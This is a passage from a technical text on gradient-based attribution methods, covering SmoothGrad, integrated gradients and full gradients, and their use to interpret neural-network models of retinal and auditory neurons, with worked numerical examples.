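where a is a random input from the cloud and Σ is the cloud's covariance matrix. This is also the formula for a linear receptive field, with a cloud around one stimulus in place of the full set of stimuli. A neuroscientist who adds noise to a photograph and averages the noise patterns, weighted by the spikes they evoke, is estimating the same quantity. The result is a local spike-triggered average.

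The methods still differ in how many samples they need, because each gradient contains a slope for every input, while each output is a single number. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the number of samples needed for SmoothGrad grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while the number needed for the regression grows slightly faster than linearly. In their experiments the two methods agreed after about 100 samples, but those models had between 2 and 15 inputs, far fewer than an image has pixels.

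The proof does not cover LIME as people usually run it, because the standard software first sorts each feature's values into bins and the penalty can set small weights to zero. The distance weighting matters less, because regression on evenly spread copies with Gaussian weights is equivalent, in the limit, to regression on Gaussian-distributed copies.

A local spike-triggered average also does not strictly require Gaussian noise. If the perturbation δ is small enough for f to be approximately linear around x, then f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ · ∇f(x). Multiplying by δ and averaging gives s²∇f(x) for any uncorrelated noise with mean 0 and variance s². A faint checkerboard of random squares therefore works, even though a strong one can bias an ordinary receptive field estimate.

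### Faint checkerboards on natural images

Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, used this method on 634 ganglion cells from six mouse retinas and 50 from two retinas of axolotls, a kind of salamander. They flashed photographs for 300 milliseconds each, separated by 300 milliseconds of grey. They repeated seven or eight reference photographs for the mice and four for the axolotls, adding a different faint checkerboard each time. They mixed these with many other photographs so that the cells could not adapt to any one reference photograph. All the photographs had the same average brightness and contrast.

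They had to choose a width, which here was the strength of the checkerboard. In a calibration experiment, they tried seven strengths to find the weakest that visibly changed the spike count. This was 12.5% of a full-strength checkerboard for mice and about 3% for axolotls, which changed the firing rate by about 1.5 spikes per second. In an earlier experiment on rat retinas, Ferrari, Gardella and colleagues had instead adjusted the strength during the recording, based on the responses so far (*Closed-Loop Estimation of Retinal Network Sensitivity by Local Empirical Linearization*, 2018).

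Goldin and colleagues found a detectable local average in 443 of the 634 mouse cells and 48 of the 50 axolotl cells. In most cells, its sign matched that of the ordinary receptive field for every photograph. But about 14% of the mouse cells and 17% of the axolotl cells switched between ON and OFF. On some photographs these cells fired more when their receptive field got brighter, and on others when it got darker. In some cells the sensitive region also moved from one photograph to the next.

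An LN model with a rising output function cannot switch in this way. Its gradient is N′(k · x) k, and N′ is never negative, so the photograph can change only the gradient's length. A model with a V-shaped or squared output function could reverse the gradient, since the function's slope changes sign. But the gradient would still lie along the same filter k, so the model could not reproduce the movement of the sensitive region.

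Goldin and colleagues then fitted an LN model and a small convolutional network to the responses to 2,910 photographs without checkerboards. The network had four small filters, shared by all the cells in a recording, each followed by a smooth version of ReLU. Each cell had its own weights for combining the filter outputs. They tested both models on new photographs, using the 12 mouse cells and 7 axolotl cells that switched and had usable models. The network explained 60% of the explainable variance in mice and 73% in axolotls, compared with 43% and 48% for the LN model.

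Next they computed the network's gradient at each reference photograph. The gradients closely resembled the measured local averages, including the reversals, even though the training data contained neither the reference photographs nor any checkerboards. In both species, the network's gradients matched the averages significantly better than the LN model's did. This is a demanding test, because the network was fitted only to responses, not to their slopes. However, the researchers blurred each measured average and fitted a Gaussian bump to it before the comparison, so the result concerns only the sign, position and rough extent of the sensitive region.

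The network also suggested a mechanism. Some of its filters responded more to light in the centre and others to dark, much like ON and OFF bipolar cells, and the modelled responses of the cells that switched depended on both kinds. Removing the ON filters eliminated the model's reversals. Goldin and colleagues tested this in three more mouse retinas, where 26 cells switched. They then applied L-AP4, a drug that blocks signals from the light receptors to ON bipolar cells, and repeated the measurements.

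Only 4% of the ON averages were still present with the drug, compared with 26% of the OFF averages. The paper describes the OFF averages as largely unchanged, but about three-quarters of them had also disappeared, which it attributes to cells losing sensitivity over many hours of recording. The evidence is therefore the difference between the two survival rates, which is statistically significant (p = 0.002) and supports the claim that the reversals require both pathways. A shorter recording with less general loss of sensitivity would have been more convincing.

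Goldin and colleagues found a pattern in these reversals when they used the network to compute gradients at all 2,910 photographs. The gradients of many switching cells pointed away from a central point, so a cell's response increased with more light when the patch was bright and with less light when it was dark. A function with a minimum at uniform grey has gradients like these. One such function is local contrast, the squared difference from grey averaged over the receptive field. In mice, a model based on local contrast alone explained 48% of the variance, and the network explained 58%. In axolotls, the figures were 46% and 74%. Local contrast therefore summarises the mouse cells reasonably well but leaves out much of what the axolotl cells do.

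They also tested this pattern directly by showing photographs and their negatives. Of 39 switching cells in four mouse retinas, 57% reliably reversed their local average between the two. A pure contrast detector should reverse every time, though measurement noise would hide some reversals.

The share of cells that can switch may be larger than 14%, since Goldin and colleagues tested each cell with only a few reference photographs. The network predicts that 54% of the modelled mouse cells and 66% of the axolotl cells would switch for at least some of the 2,910 photographs. These figures come from the model's gradients, and Goldin and colleagues checked only a few of those gradients in the retina.

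### Receptive fields that move with the background

Raval and colleagues found a different cause of context dependence in the primate retina. They showed a disc with one dark half and one bright half, added several hundred random noise patterns, and averaged the patterns, weighting each by the response to it. The resulting receptive field shifted towards the dark half, and shifted the other way when they swapped the halves. The shift occurred in horizontal cells, which receive their input directly from the cones, and in ganglion cells.

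Cones adapt to the local light level, so a cone in the dark half responds more strongly to the same small change in light. To test whether this explained the shift, Raval and colleagues used a model of the cones to adjust the noise, making it weaker in the dark half and stronger in the bright half. With the adjusted noise, most of the shift disappeared in both cell types.

This works because, by the chain rule, a cell's sensitivity to light at one point is the cone's sensitivity to light there multiplied by the cell's sensitivity to that cone's signal. The background mainly changed the cone's sensitivity, and the adjusted noise compensated for that change. The receptive field moved when the experimenters measured it in units of light, but it moved much less, roughly speaking, in units of cone output.

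Interleaving the photographs in the mouse experiment rules out slow adaptation to a single image, but not this kind of fast, local adaptation. Local adaptation can shift a receptive field by changing the relative strength of its parts. It would not by itself turn an ON response into an OFF response, because it does not reverse the direction in which a cone's signal changes with light. The convergence of ON and OFF pathways therefore remains the better explanation for the reversals.

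### Dynamic receptive fields

Perturbing a stimulus takes many repetitions, so researchers often fit a network to ordinary responses and compute the network's gradient instead. Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses*, did this for human hearing. Five patients with electrodes in their brains for epilepsy treatment listened to 30 minutes of stories. The researchers analysed 97 electrode sites that responded to speech. Fifty were in Heschl's gyrus, which contains the primary auditory cortex, and 47 were in the superior temporal gyrus, a mostly higher-level area. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons.

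For each site, the researchers trained a convolutional ReLU network to predict the response from the last 400 milliseconds of sound, divided into 32 frequency bands. Multiplying together the weights of the units that are active at a given moment gives a single linear filter, which is the network's gradient for that stretch of sound. They call this filter the dynamic spectrotemporal receptive field.

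In most ReLU networks this filter would describe only the slope of the output. Here it also reproduces the output itself, because Keshishian and colleagues left the constants out of every layer except the last. Each linear region then has the form

f(x) = ∇f(x) · x + b,

with the same constant b everywhere. The V-shaped cell has this form too, with b = 0. At x = −2 its gradient is −0.6, and −0.6 × −2 gives the correct output of 1.2. The filter is thus an exact account of the network's output at each moment, although a larger change in the sound can switch units and produce a different filter.

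The networks predicted responses to new sentences better than linear receptive fields did at 87 of the 97 sites. On average, the share of explainable variance they captured was 0.10 higher. The gain was 0.07 in Heschl's gyrus and 0.13 in the superior temporal gyrus, which suggests that responses are more nonlinear in the higher area. An LN model also improved on the linear receptive fields, but by less.

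The researchers tracked how the filters changed over time and identified three kinds of nonlinearity. In a gain change, the filter keeps its shape but becomes stronger or weaker. In a temporal hold, the filter's delay increases as time passes, so that it stays aligned with the same sound. If it weights a burst that occurred 50 milliseconds ago, then 10 milliseconds later it weights the same burst at a delay of 60 milliseconds. The site can therefore respond for a long time to a very short sound, whereas a linear filter with a long response would blur the timing. In a shape change, the filter becomes sensitive to a different pattern of frequencies and times.

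Gain changes were about equally large in the two areas. Temporal holds averaged about 100 milliseconds in Heschl's gyrus and 157 in the superior temporal gyrus, where shape changes were also larger. Together, the three measures predicted how much a site gained from the network, with a correlation of 0.76, but they overlap considerably, so it is hard to say which is responsible at a particular site. When the researchers grouped the filters at each site by shape, about 85% of sites had only one main group. Most sites therefore seem to vary around one filter rather than alternate between several.

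Averaged over all the test sentences, the dynamic filters closely resembled the ordinary linear field of the same site, though less so at more nonlinear sites. Stein's lemma does not guarantee this match, because speech is far from Gaussian, but we would expect it if the linear field were roughly an average of local slopes.

In *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023) later applied the method to single neurons, recording 685 in the superior temporal gyrus of eight patients during surgery. A network explained more variance than a linear field for most neurons, and 189 neurons had significant dynamic fields. One group of 110 of these mainly showed gain changes and temporal holds and tended to lie deeper in the cortex, while the other 79 mainly showed shape changes.

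The difference in depth is interesting because the method had no information about the neurons' locations. But the patients heard only about eight minutes of sentences, and significant linear fields had an average correlation of just 0.17 with the neurons' responses. The grouping of neurons is therefore more believable than the exact filter of a single neuron at a given moment.

### From the network's gradient to the neuron's

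A network can predict responses well and still have the wrong gradient. The functions x³ and x³ + 0.01 sin(100x) never differ by more than 0.01, but at x = 0 their slopes are 0 and 1. An experimenter could not distinguish the two functions using a recording with ordinary noise.

Correlated stimuli make the problem worse, as they did for the retinal filters fitted to movies. If two neighbouring frequency bands always rise and fall together in speech and a neuron responds only to the first, networks with gradients [1, 0] and [0.5, 0.5] predict its responses equally well.

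To check their filters for consistency, Keshishian and colleagues trained 20 networks per site, each without a different twentieth of the data, and kept only the filter entries that had the same sign in at least 19. They also compared networks with different random starting weights and found similar filters. These checks guard against accidents of training but cannot detect an error that all the networks share. The training procedure encourages such errors because it penalizes large weights. With two interchangeable bands, the networks would all tend to learn weights like [0.5, 0.5], which would misdescribe the neuron.

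Goldin and colleagues also note that Maheswaranathan and colleagues had already seen the gradient change sign in a network fitted to retinal responses to movies, but had not measured the change in the retina. Goldin and colleagues measured it with the faint checkerboards, which also distinguished the models in a way that prediction scores could not. The checkerboards showed that the LN model did not reproduce the sign change, whereas its lower prediction score showed only that it was missing something.

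The "most exciting image" experiments on mouse visual cortex provide some indirect evidence that a network's gradients can be right. If most of the gradients used to produce an image had been badly wrong, the image would probably not have excited the real neuron so strongly. But the experiments tested only the final image of a long series of gradient steps, so they are weak evidence about the gradient at any one natural image.

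No comparable test supports the dynamic fields in human auditory cortex. Measuring a full local average there would require playing the same moment of speech hundreds of times with different faint sounds added, which is unrealistic during surgery. Checking a single prediction requires far fewer presentations. If the network and the linear field make opposite predictions about whether a little extra energy in one frequency band would raise or lower the response at a given moment, the experimenter can play the sentence with and without the extra sound, repeating both versions until the difference is clear.

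## Adding up gradients along a path from a baseline

Noisy copies of an input show how a model responds near that input, but not why its output there differs from its output at a distant reference, such as a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input. For the one-ReLU network, only this average gave the feature's contribution, and the fundamental theorem of calculus explains why.

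### From slopes to a difference

Let x be the input and x′ the baseline, and let g(α) be the output after a fraction α of the straight journey from x′ to x:

g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)).

Since g has only one variable, its total change is the integral of its slope:

f(x) − f(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα.

By the chain rule, that slope is a sum with one term per feature. If ∂ᵢf is the partial derivative with respect to feature i, then

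g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating each term separately gives each feature its score:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Completeness follows because the scores are the parts of an integral that equals f(x) − f(x′). For the saturating function 1 − exp(−5x), with input 1 and baseline 0, gradient times input gave 0.034. Integrated gradients gives 0.993, the function's full increase, because it averages the gradient over the whole path, including the steep part near 0.

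The corners of a ReLU network don't affect the scores if the line crosses them only at isolated points. But the line can also run along a corner. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the scores depend on which slope the software uses there.

### How many steps

In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line, averages the results and multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise users to check that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, and to use more points if they don't.

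Wrong scores can pass this check. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 0.5) + max(x₂ − 0.5, 0)

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Only x₁ affects the output in the first half of the journey, and only x₂ in the second half, so the correct scores are 0.5 each. A single gradient, computed at the baseline, gives scores of 1 and 0. Their total is exactly right.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured such errors by computing integrated gradients exactly for ReLU networks. The line passes through a finite number of linear regions, and the gradient is constant in each, so the calculation needs only one gradient per region, weighted by the length of the line inside that region. Their algorithm finds the borders between regions layer by layer. On any stretch of the line where the earlier layers are linear, a unit's input to its ReLU also changes linearly,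 and the line crosses a border where that input reaches zero. If the input goes from −1 to 3, for example, the border is a quarter of the way along the stretch.

They tested three networks that classify small colour photographs, using a black image as the baseline. When they chose the number of points by the completeness check, the scores were off by 24% to 45% on average. Excluding images that needed more than 1,000 points, getting reliably within 5% took an average of 137 to 269 points, depending on the network. The trapezoidal rule, which gives the two endpoints half weight, reduced this average to between 92 and 223.

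The one-ReLU network shows why the trapezoidal rule helps. With five steps from 0 to 2, using the gradient at the start of each step gives a score of 1.2, and using the gradient at the end gives 0.8. The trapezoidal rule averages the two, which gives the correct score of 1.0.

The exact method needed about 2,600 to 14,000 gradients per image on the same networks. It is therefore most useful for finding out, on a sample of images, how many points the faster approximation needs.

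### One product, several answers

Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ equals 6 at (2, 3). On the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 in x₁ gives x₁ a score of 3. The partial derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, and x₂ changes by 3, so its score is also 3.

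Now suppose x₁ moves first. While it goes from 0 to 2, x₂ is still 0 and the output doesn't change, so x₁ scores 0. Then x₂ goes from 0 to 3 and the output rises to 6, so the whole increase is attributed to x₂.

For any path γ(α) from the baseline to the input, the score of feature i is

∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(γ(α)) γᵢ′(α) dα.

Sundararajan and colleagues call attributions of this form path methods. The chain-rule argument works for each of them, so they all satisfy completeness.

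| Baseline | Path to (2, 3) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Straight | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | x₁ first | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | x₂ first | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | Along the curve x₂ = 0.75x₁² | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | Straight | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (2, 0) | Straight | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With (1, 1) as the baseline, the scores add up to 5 because the output there is already 1. The last row has the same scores as the second, so changing the baseline can have the same effect as changing the path.

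### Axioms from cost sharing

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could find no experiment that would separate a bad attribution from a badly behaved model. If scrambling the top-scoring pixels barely lowers the output, the scores may be wrong, or the network may react oddly to a scrambled picture. Besides completeness, they ask for four properties:

- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores.
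- Dummy: a feature that the function doesn't depend on scores zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Some popular alternatives to integrated gradients violate implementation invariance. The networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) always have the same output. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT replaces each unit's slope with the ratio of its total output change to its total input change. This ratio is ½ for the outer ReLU of the first network and 1 for that of the second, so DeepLIFT gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the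 second.

Economists had already studied the same problem under the name cost sharing. Participants in a joint project have to divide its cost, which depends on how much each of them demands. With zero demand as the baseline, integrated gradients is the Aumann–Shapley rule of 1974. The rule scales up all demands together from zero and charges each participant, per unit, their average marginal cost along the way. If two participants demand 2 and 3 units and the cost is x₁x₂, they pay 1.5 and 1 per unit, or 3 each.

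Sundararajan and colleagues used this literature to argue that the straight path is special. First, they cited a theorem by Friedman as proof that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, dummy and linearity. Second, they proved that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. On any other path, there is a stage where one feature has moved further towards its final value than another. They constructed a function that treats the two features alike but changes only during that stage, so they get unequal scores.

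The first step has a gap. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022), Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that charges are never negative, and neither assumption holds for neural networks in general. In the product example, doubling the scores from the x₁-first path and subtracting those from the x₂-first path gives −6 for x₁ and 12 for x₂. This method satisfies all four properties but isn't a path method. The scores still add up to 6, but x₁ has a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output. The study finds the same gap in later proofs that also require the scores to stay the same when a feature's units change.

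*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repairs the argument with different axioms. It characterizes path methods by completeness, dummy, linearity and "non-decreasing positivity". The last of these excludes the −6, because it forbids negative scores when the function never decreases on the way from baseline to input. To single out integrated gradients, the paper replaces non-decreasing positivity with "symmetric monotonicity", which roughly means that a feature with a steeper slope than another everywhere must score at least as much per unit of change.

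The repaired theorems are sound, but people can reasonably reject the axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge an alternative, the Shapley–Shubik method, which moves one feature at a time and averages over every possible order. For the product at (2, 3), it gives 3 and 3, the same as the straight path. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives everything to x₁, which is the smaller value all along the line, while the average over orders gives each feature ½. Integrated gradients identifies the feature that limits the output, while the average reflects that neither feature can raise it alone from the baseline. They call the choice between methods "somewhat subjective", which seems right. A stronger reason to prefer the straight path is that it needs less computation, since a single order for an image of 10,000 pixels takes 10,000 runs of the network.

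### The choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero, but a map made with that baseline would contain traces of the microscope. For images they use a black image. For text they use an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word) of all zeros, although no actual word has it.

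The main objection to a black baseline is that black pixels always score zero, as they do with gradient times input, so the map for a black cat may leave out most of the cat. Sarpong and Commey review several replacements. One is the average training image, but for a large photo collection this is close to uniform grey, so grey pixels have the same problem. Another is a blurred copy of the photograph, which keeps its colours and removes detail, but any pixel that blurring leaves unchanged, such as one in the middle of a clear sky, scores zero.

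Expected gradients, which Sarpong and Commey credit to Erion and colleagues, averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baselines. In the product example, averaging over the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives scores of 2.5 and 3. They total 5.5, which is the output of 6 minus the average baseline output of 0.5. The method needs little extra computation, because each gradient can use a new random baseline and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input.

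Expected gradients average attributions over many baselines, so a pixel is guaranteed a score of zero only if it matches every baseline. But contributions relative to different baselines can still cancel. In a linear model, the score is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average over the baselines, so a patient of average age gets a score of zero for age even if the model relies on age more than on any other feature.

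The scores' dependence on the baseline is a defect only if people expect one set of scores to answer every question. A rejected loan applicant may want to know what set them apart from a typical applicant, or from a particular person who got a loan, and each comparison has its own baseline. Photographs rarely have such a natural comparison, so it is safer to compute the map with several baselines and rely on the regions that score highly in all of them.

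### The choice of path

The model's output can barely change along most of the straight line. For the "fireboat" photograph, nearly all of the attribution comes from very dark copies of the picture, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues criticize the average over orders because mixing features of the input and the baseline can create unfamiliar inputs, but the concern about unfamiliar inputs also applies to their own path.

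Several methods change the path. In guided integrated gradients, the partial derivatives along the path determine which features move next. The method satisfies completeness but, as Sarpong and Commey note, does not preserve symmetry. It is also not linear in general, because two models can produce different paths. Blur integrated gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy and gradually sharpens it, so every image along the path looks like an out-of-focus photograph. The scores then describe detail at different scales instead of the brightness of single pixels.

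Manifold versions find a path through realistic inputs, using a generative model trained to produce them. Geodesic versions choose the shortest path under a distance measure that lengthens paths through undesirable regions. If the realistic inputs in the product example lay on the curve x₂ = 0.75x₁², a path along that curve would attribute 2 to x₁ and 4 to x₂, instead of 3 to each.

Keeping the path on realistic inputs does not fully solve the problem, as the earlier example of the dishonest bank shows. Its gradient for gender, income and taxes was [0.9, 400.1, −1000], and taxes were always 0.4 times income. If two applicants of the same gender have incomes that differ by 1, their taxes differ by 0.4. Every point on the line between them is a possible applicant, yet income gets an attribution of 400.1 and taxes −400, for a total of 0.1.

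The total depends only on the outputs at the two ends, which are realistic. The method splits this total using partial derivatives, each of which describes a change in one feature while the others stay fixed. Raising income without raising taxes immediately leads away from the data, so the split can depend on unrealistic inputs even when the path is realistic. Projecting the gradient onto the data surface first, as Anders and colleagues suggest, removes this dependence and changes the scores to about 0.086 and 0.014. They still add up to 0.1 because the path never leaves the surface.

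### A smaller circuit for the retina

Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, used integrated gradients to go beyond the linear receptive field. They studied a three-layer convolutional network that earlier work had trained to predict how salamander ganglion cells respond to natural movies. Its input is a short clip of 50 by 50 pixels and 40 time bins, or 100,000 contrast values. Their baseline is a screen with zero contrast, which they assume evokes no response. Completeness then gives the response r to a stimulus s as

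r = Σᵢ χᵢ(s) sᵢ,

where χᵢ(s) is the partial derivative averaged between the blank screen and s. They call χ an effective linear response function, because the formula looks like that of a linear receptive field.

Unlike a receptive field, χ changes with the stimulus. For a response of x², the slope at the blank screen is 0, which predicts no response to any stimulus. The effective slope at x = 3 is 3, and 3 × 3 gives the correct response of 9. With one input, though, the effective slope is the response divided by the stimulus, so multiplying it by the stimulus always gives the exact response. The method is informative only when it divides a response among many inputs or units.

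Tanaka and colleagues mostly divided it among the 10,368 units of the first layer, which earlier work had matched to bipolar cells. A unit's score is its filter output times an effective weight, averaged along the path in the same way. Many classic test stimuli are uniform across the screen, so they could add up the scores over positions, leaving one number for each of the eight filter types. They then built a smaller circuit from the types with large scores. Researchers now use similar path averages to find circuits in language models.

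One of the responses they explained occurs when a regular series of flashes stops. Many ganglion cells then fire a burst larger than their response to any flash, and the delay of the burst grows with the interval between flashes. The reduced circuit has three filter types:

- An OFF filter produces the small responses to the flashes.
- An ON filter with an early peak and a long tail adds up several past flashes, so it contributes more when they come quickly.
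- An ON filter with a late peak reacts only to the last flash and contributes equally at all flash rates.

When the flashes come more slowly, the early contribution shrinks and the burst peaks later. One earlier model required bipolar cells to oscillate in step with the flashes, but recordings did not confirm this. A second model shifted the start of the burst but not its peak.

The same method gave circuits of two filter types for three other responses. Ganglion cells respond sooner to a larger drop in brightness because slow ON inhibition grows with the size of the drop and cuts off the late part of a fast OFF response. When a moving bar reverses, one filter type's effective weights flip sign and cause a burst, while inhibition from a second type keeps the burst's delay constant. For a bar in steady motion, inhibition reduces activity on the trailing side, which shifts the peak forward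 and compensates for delays in the retina.

Tanaka and colleagues checked these circuits against published experiments and models, without new recordings. Drug experiments had already shown that the burst after a missing flash requires ON bipolar cells, and that the timing effect requires both ON and OFF cells. The circuits for the last three responses broadly agree with existing models. This is encouraging because the network was trained only on natural movies, without these mechanisms built in. But the agreement is partly qualitative, and the researchers knew the accepted explanations when choosing which units to keep. The three-filter account of the missing flash is new and remains a hypothesis about the retina. The researchers also leave open whether networks trained from other starting weights would reduce to the same circuits.

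Their supplement gives a good example of choosing a baseline to suit the question. With a blank screen as the baseline, any moment of zero contrast must score zero, which makes it hard to attribute anything to a missing flash. So they also used an uninterrupted series of flashes as the baseline and compared it with a series that stops. The attribution then concentrated on the first missing flash.

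### Networks with known answers

Researchers have used integrated gradients to find faults in trained networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a given target, and found that several atoms had identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours. They traced this to the network's architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. They could confirm the cause by inspecting the design, but usually nobody knows what the correct scores would be.

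Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network passes messages between neighbouring atoms to detect one chemical group, or motif, and each classified millions of molecules without an error. Because the rule is known, we also know that the correct explanation is the set of atoms in the motif.

Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random motif atom above a random other atom in the same molecule, so guessing would score 0.5. For networks whose output saturates at 1, integrated gradients averaged 0.999. The plain gradient and gradient times input both scored 0.5, because the output is flat at every real molecule. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every tested molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs.

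For one of the other three motifs, it ranked some atoms wrongly in about 15% of molecules. The baseline sets all features to zero, so the path passes through molecules in which every atom and bond is, say, 97% present. One unit in this network detects a nitrogen with four carbon neighbours. Each carbon's message is the product of three numbers, for the sender, the receiver and the bond, and at a fraction α of the path each number equals α. The unit's value is therefore

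ReLU(4α³ − 3).

The unit's value is 1 for the complete molecule and 0 until α reaches about 0.91. Above that, a small increase in any of the four carbons raises the value, even if that carbon is not part of the motif. Later layers have their own thresholds, so in the example that Matuszek and colleagues trace, the effect reaches the output only from about α = 0.96. In that short stretch, an irrelevant carbon gets a higher score than two of the motif's atoms.

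Removing this carbon from the real molecule doesn't change the network's answer, because another unit detects the nitrogen with three carbons. But the network can give the wrong answer when the carbon is only partly present, so the attribution that leaks to this carbon comes from molecules that cannot exist.

Matuszek and colleagues then deliberately made the leak worse. They rebuilt the network for a simple motif, a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, and added layers that pass redundant messages between neighbours. Its classifications of real molecules stayed the same, but integrated gradients now ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of the molecules. The average ranking score was still 0.97, so a high average can coexist with frequent small errors.

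This does not violate implementation invariance, because the axiom applies only to networks that agree on every input, including molecules that cannot exist, and these two networks differ on partly present molecules. The axiom is therefore less useful to chemists, who care about real molecules, than its name suggests.

Another hand-built network, of a more common design, represents oxygen by a row of zeros. The baseline value is also zero, so oxygen scores zero even where the network's output depends on it, just as a black pixel does. This was one reason integrated gradients averaged only 0.71 on this network and did not rank all the atoms correctly in any of 9,999 molecules.

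Matuszek and colleagues make no claim about how often such leaks occur in trained networks. Their results are strong evidence that integrated gradients can give wrong attributions even when the network is right, and that a small design change can turn near-perfect explanations into poor ones.

### What lies off the path

Pramanik and colleagues give an example in which they consider integrated gradients to fail. Their function is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), with baseline (−1, −1) and input (0, 0). The function outputs zero along the whole line between these points, so every gradient is zero and both features score zero. Yet raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1.

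The scores are correct for this comparison because the output is 0 at both ends, so there is no difference to explain and completeness holds. The nearest point where the unit switches on is as far from the input as the baseline is. With baseline (0, 0) and input (2.1, 0), the line crosses into the region where the unit is on, and x₁ gets the full 0.1. Someone who wants to know what could turn the unit on needs to try other inputs.

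A score can be zero even when the output changes along the line from the baseline to the input, because positive and negative slopes can cancel. This happens for x² with baseline −3 and input 3.

The scores do not constrain the function away from the line. For example, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂ + (3x₁ − 2x₂)² have the same outputs and gradients everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), because the squared term and its gradient are zero there. Both functions therefore give each feature a score of 3. At (2, 0), however, the first function equals 0 and the second equals 36.

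## Whether scores can both add up to the output and show sensitivity

In most networks, integrated gradients gives scores that add up to the output but don't show how sensitive the output is to each input, while the plain gradient shows the sensitivity but doesn't give the total. In one kind of network the two methods agree, and a single gradient provides both.

### Networks without biases

A bias is the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum of inputs. A ReLU network without biases satisfies

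f(x) = ∇f(x) · x

wherever the gradient exists, so gradient times input adds up exactly to the output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove this from the way such a network scales. Doubling every input doubles the value that reaches each unit in the first layer. No unit switches on or off, so the layer's outputs also double, and the same then happens in every later layer. In general, f(kx) = k f(x) for any positive k. Differentiating both sides with respect to k at k = 1 gives the identity.

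For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2 ReLU(x₂). At (3, 1), both units are on, the output is 4 and the gradient is [1, 1]. Gradient times input gives scores of 3 and 1, which add up to 4. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores, because moving along the line from zero only rescales the input, which doesn't change the gradient.

Keshishian and colleagues used nearly the same identity for their auditory cortex filters, with biases only in the last layer of the network. Most ReLU networks have biases throughout. The one-ReLU network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has two biases, and its output doesn't scale with its input. It outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5 but only 1 at x = 2, where gradient times input is 0.

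### A term for every bias

Srinivas and Fleuret repair the identity by giving each bias a score of its own:

f(x) = ∇f(x) · x + Σⱼ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ.

The proof treats each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so the first identity applies to it. For the one-ReLU network, the outer bias is the 1 at the front of the formula and the inner bias is the 1 inside the ReLU.

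| Input | Gradient × input | Outer bias | Inner bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient and the bias terms together are called the full gradient. Both are constant within a linear region, and together they always account for the whole output. At x = 2, the full gradient attributes nothing to the input and everything to the outer bias. This accurately describes the formula that applies there, but it may disappoint someone who wanted to know how much moving x from the baseline to 2 contributed to the output.

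Within a linear region the network computes w · x + c. The bias terms add up to c, but each term's share depends on how the network is implemented. For example, x − ReLU(x − 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at every input. The first form has one bias, which scores 0 at x = 0.5 and 1 at x = 2, while the second divides the same totals between two biases. Full gradients therefore lack implementation invariance. This matters little for studying the units of one particular network, but more for studying the function it computes.

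Networks with other nonlinearities need further terms. If a unit applies a smooth function σ to its input z, the gradient accounts for zσ′(z) of its output. Srinivas and Fleuret treat the remainder, σ(z) − zσ′(z), as an implicit bias. Batch normalization also produces implicit biases because it subtracts running averages. Srinivas and Fleuret found that implicit biases were often much larger than explicit ones in practical networks.

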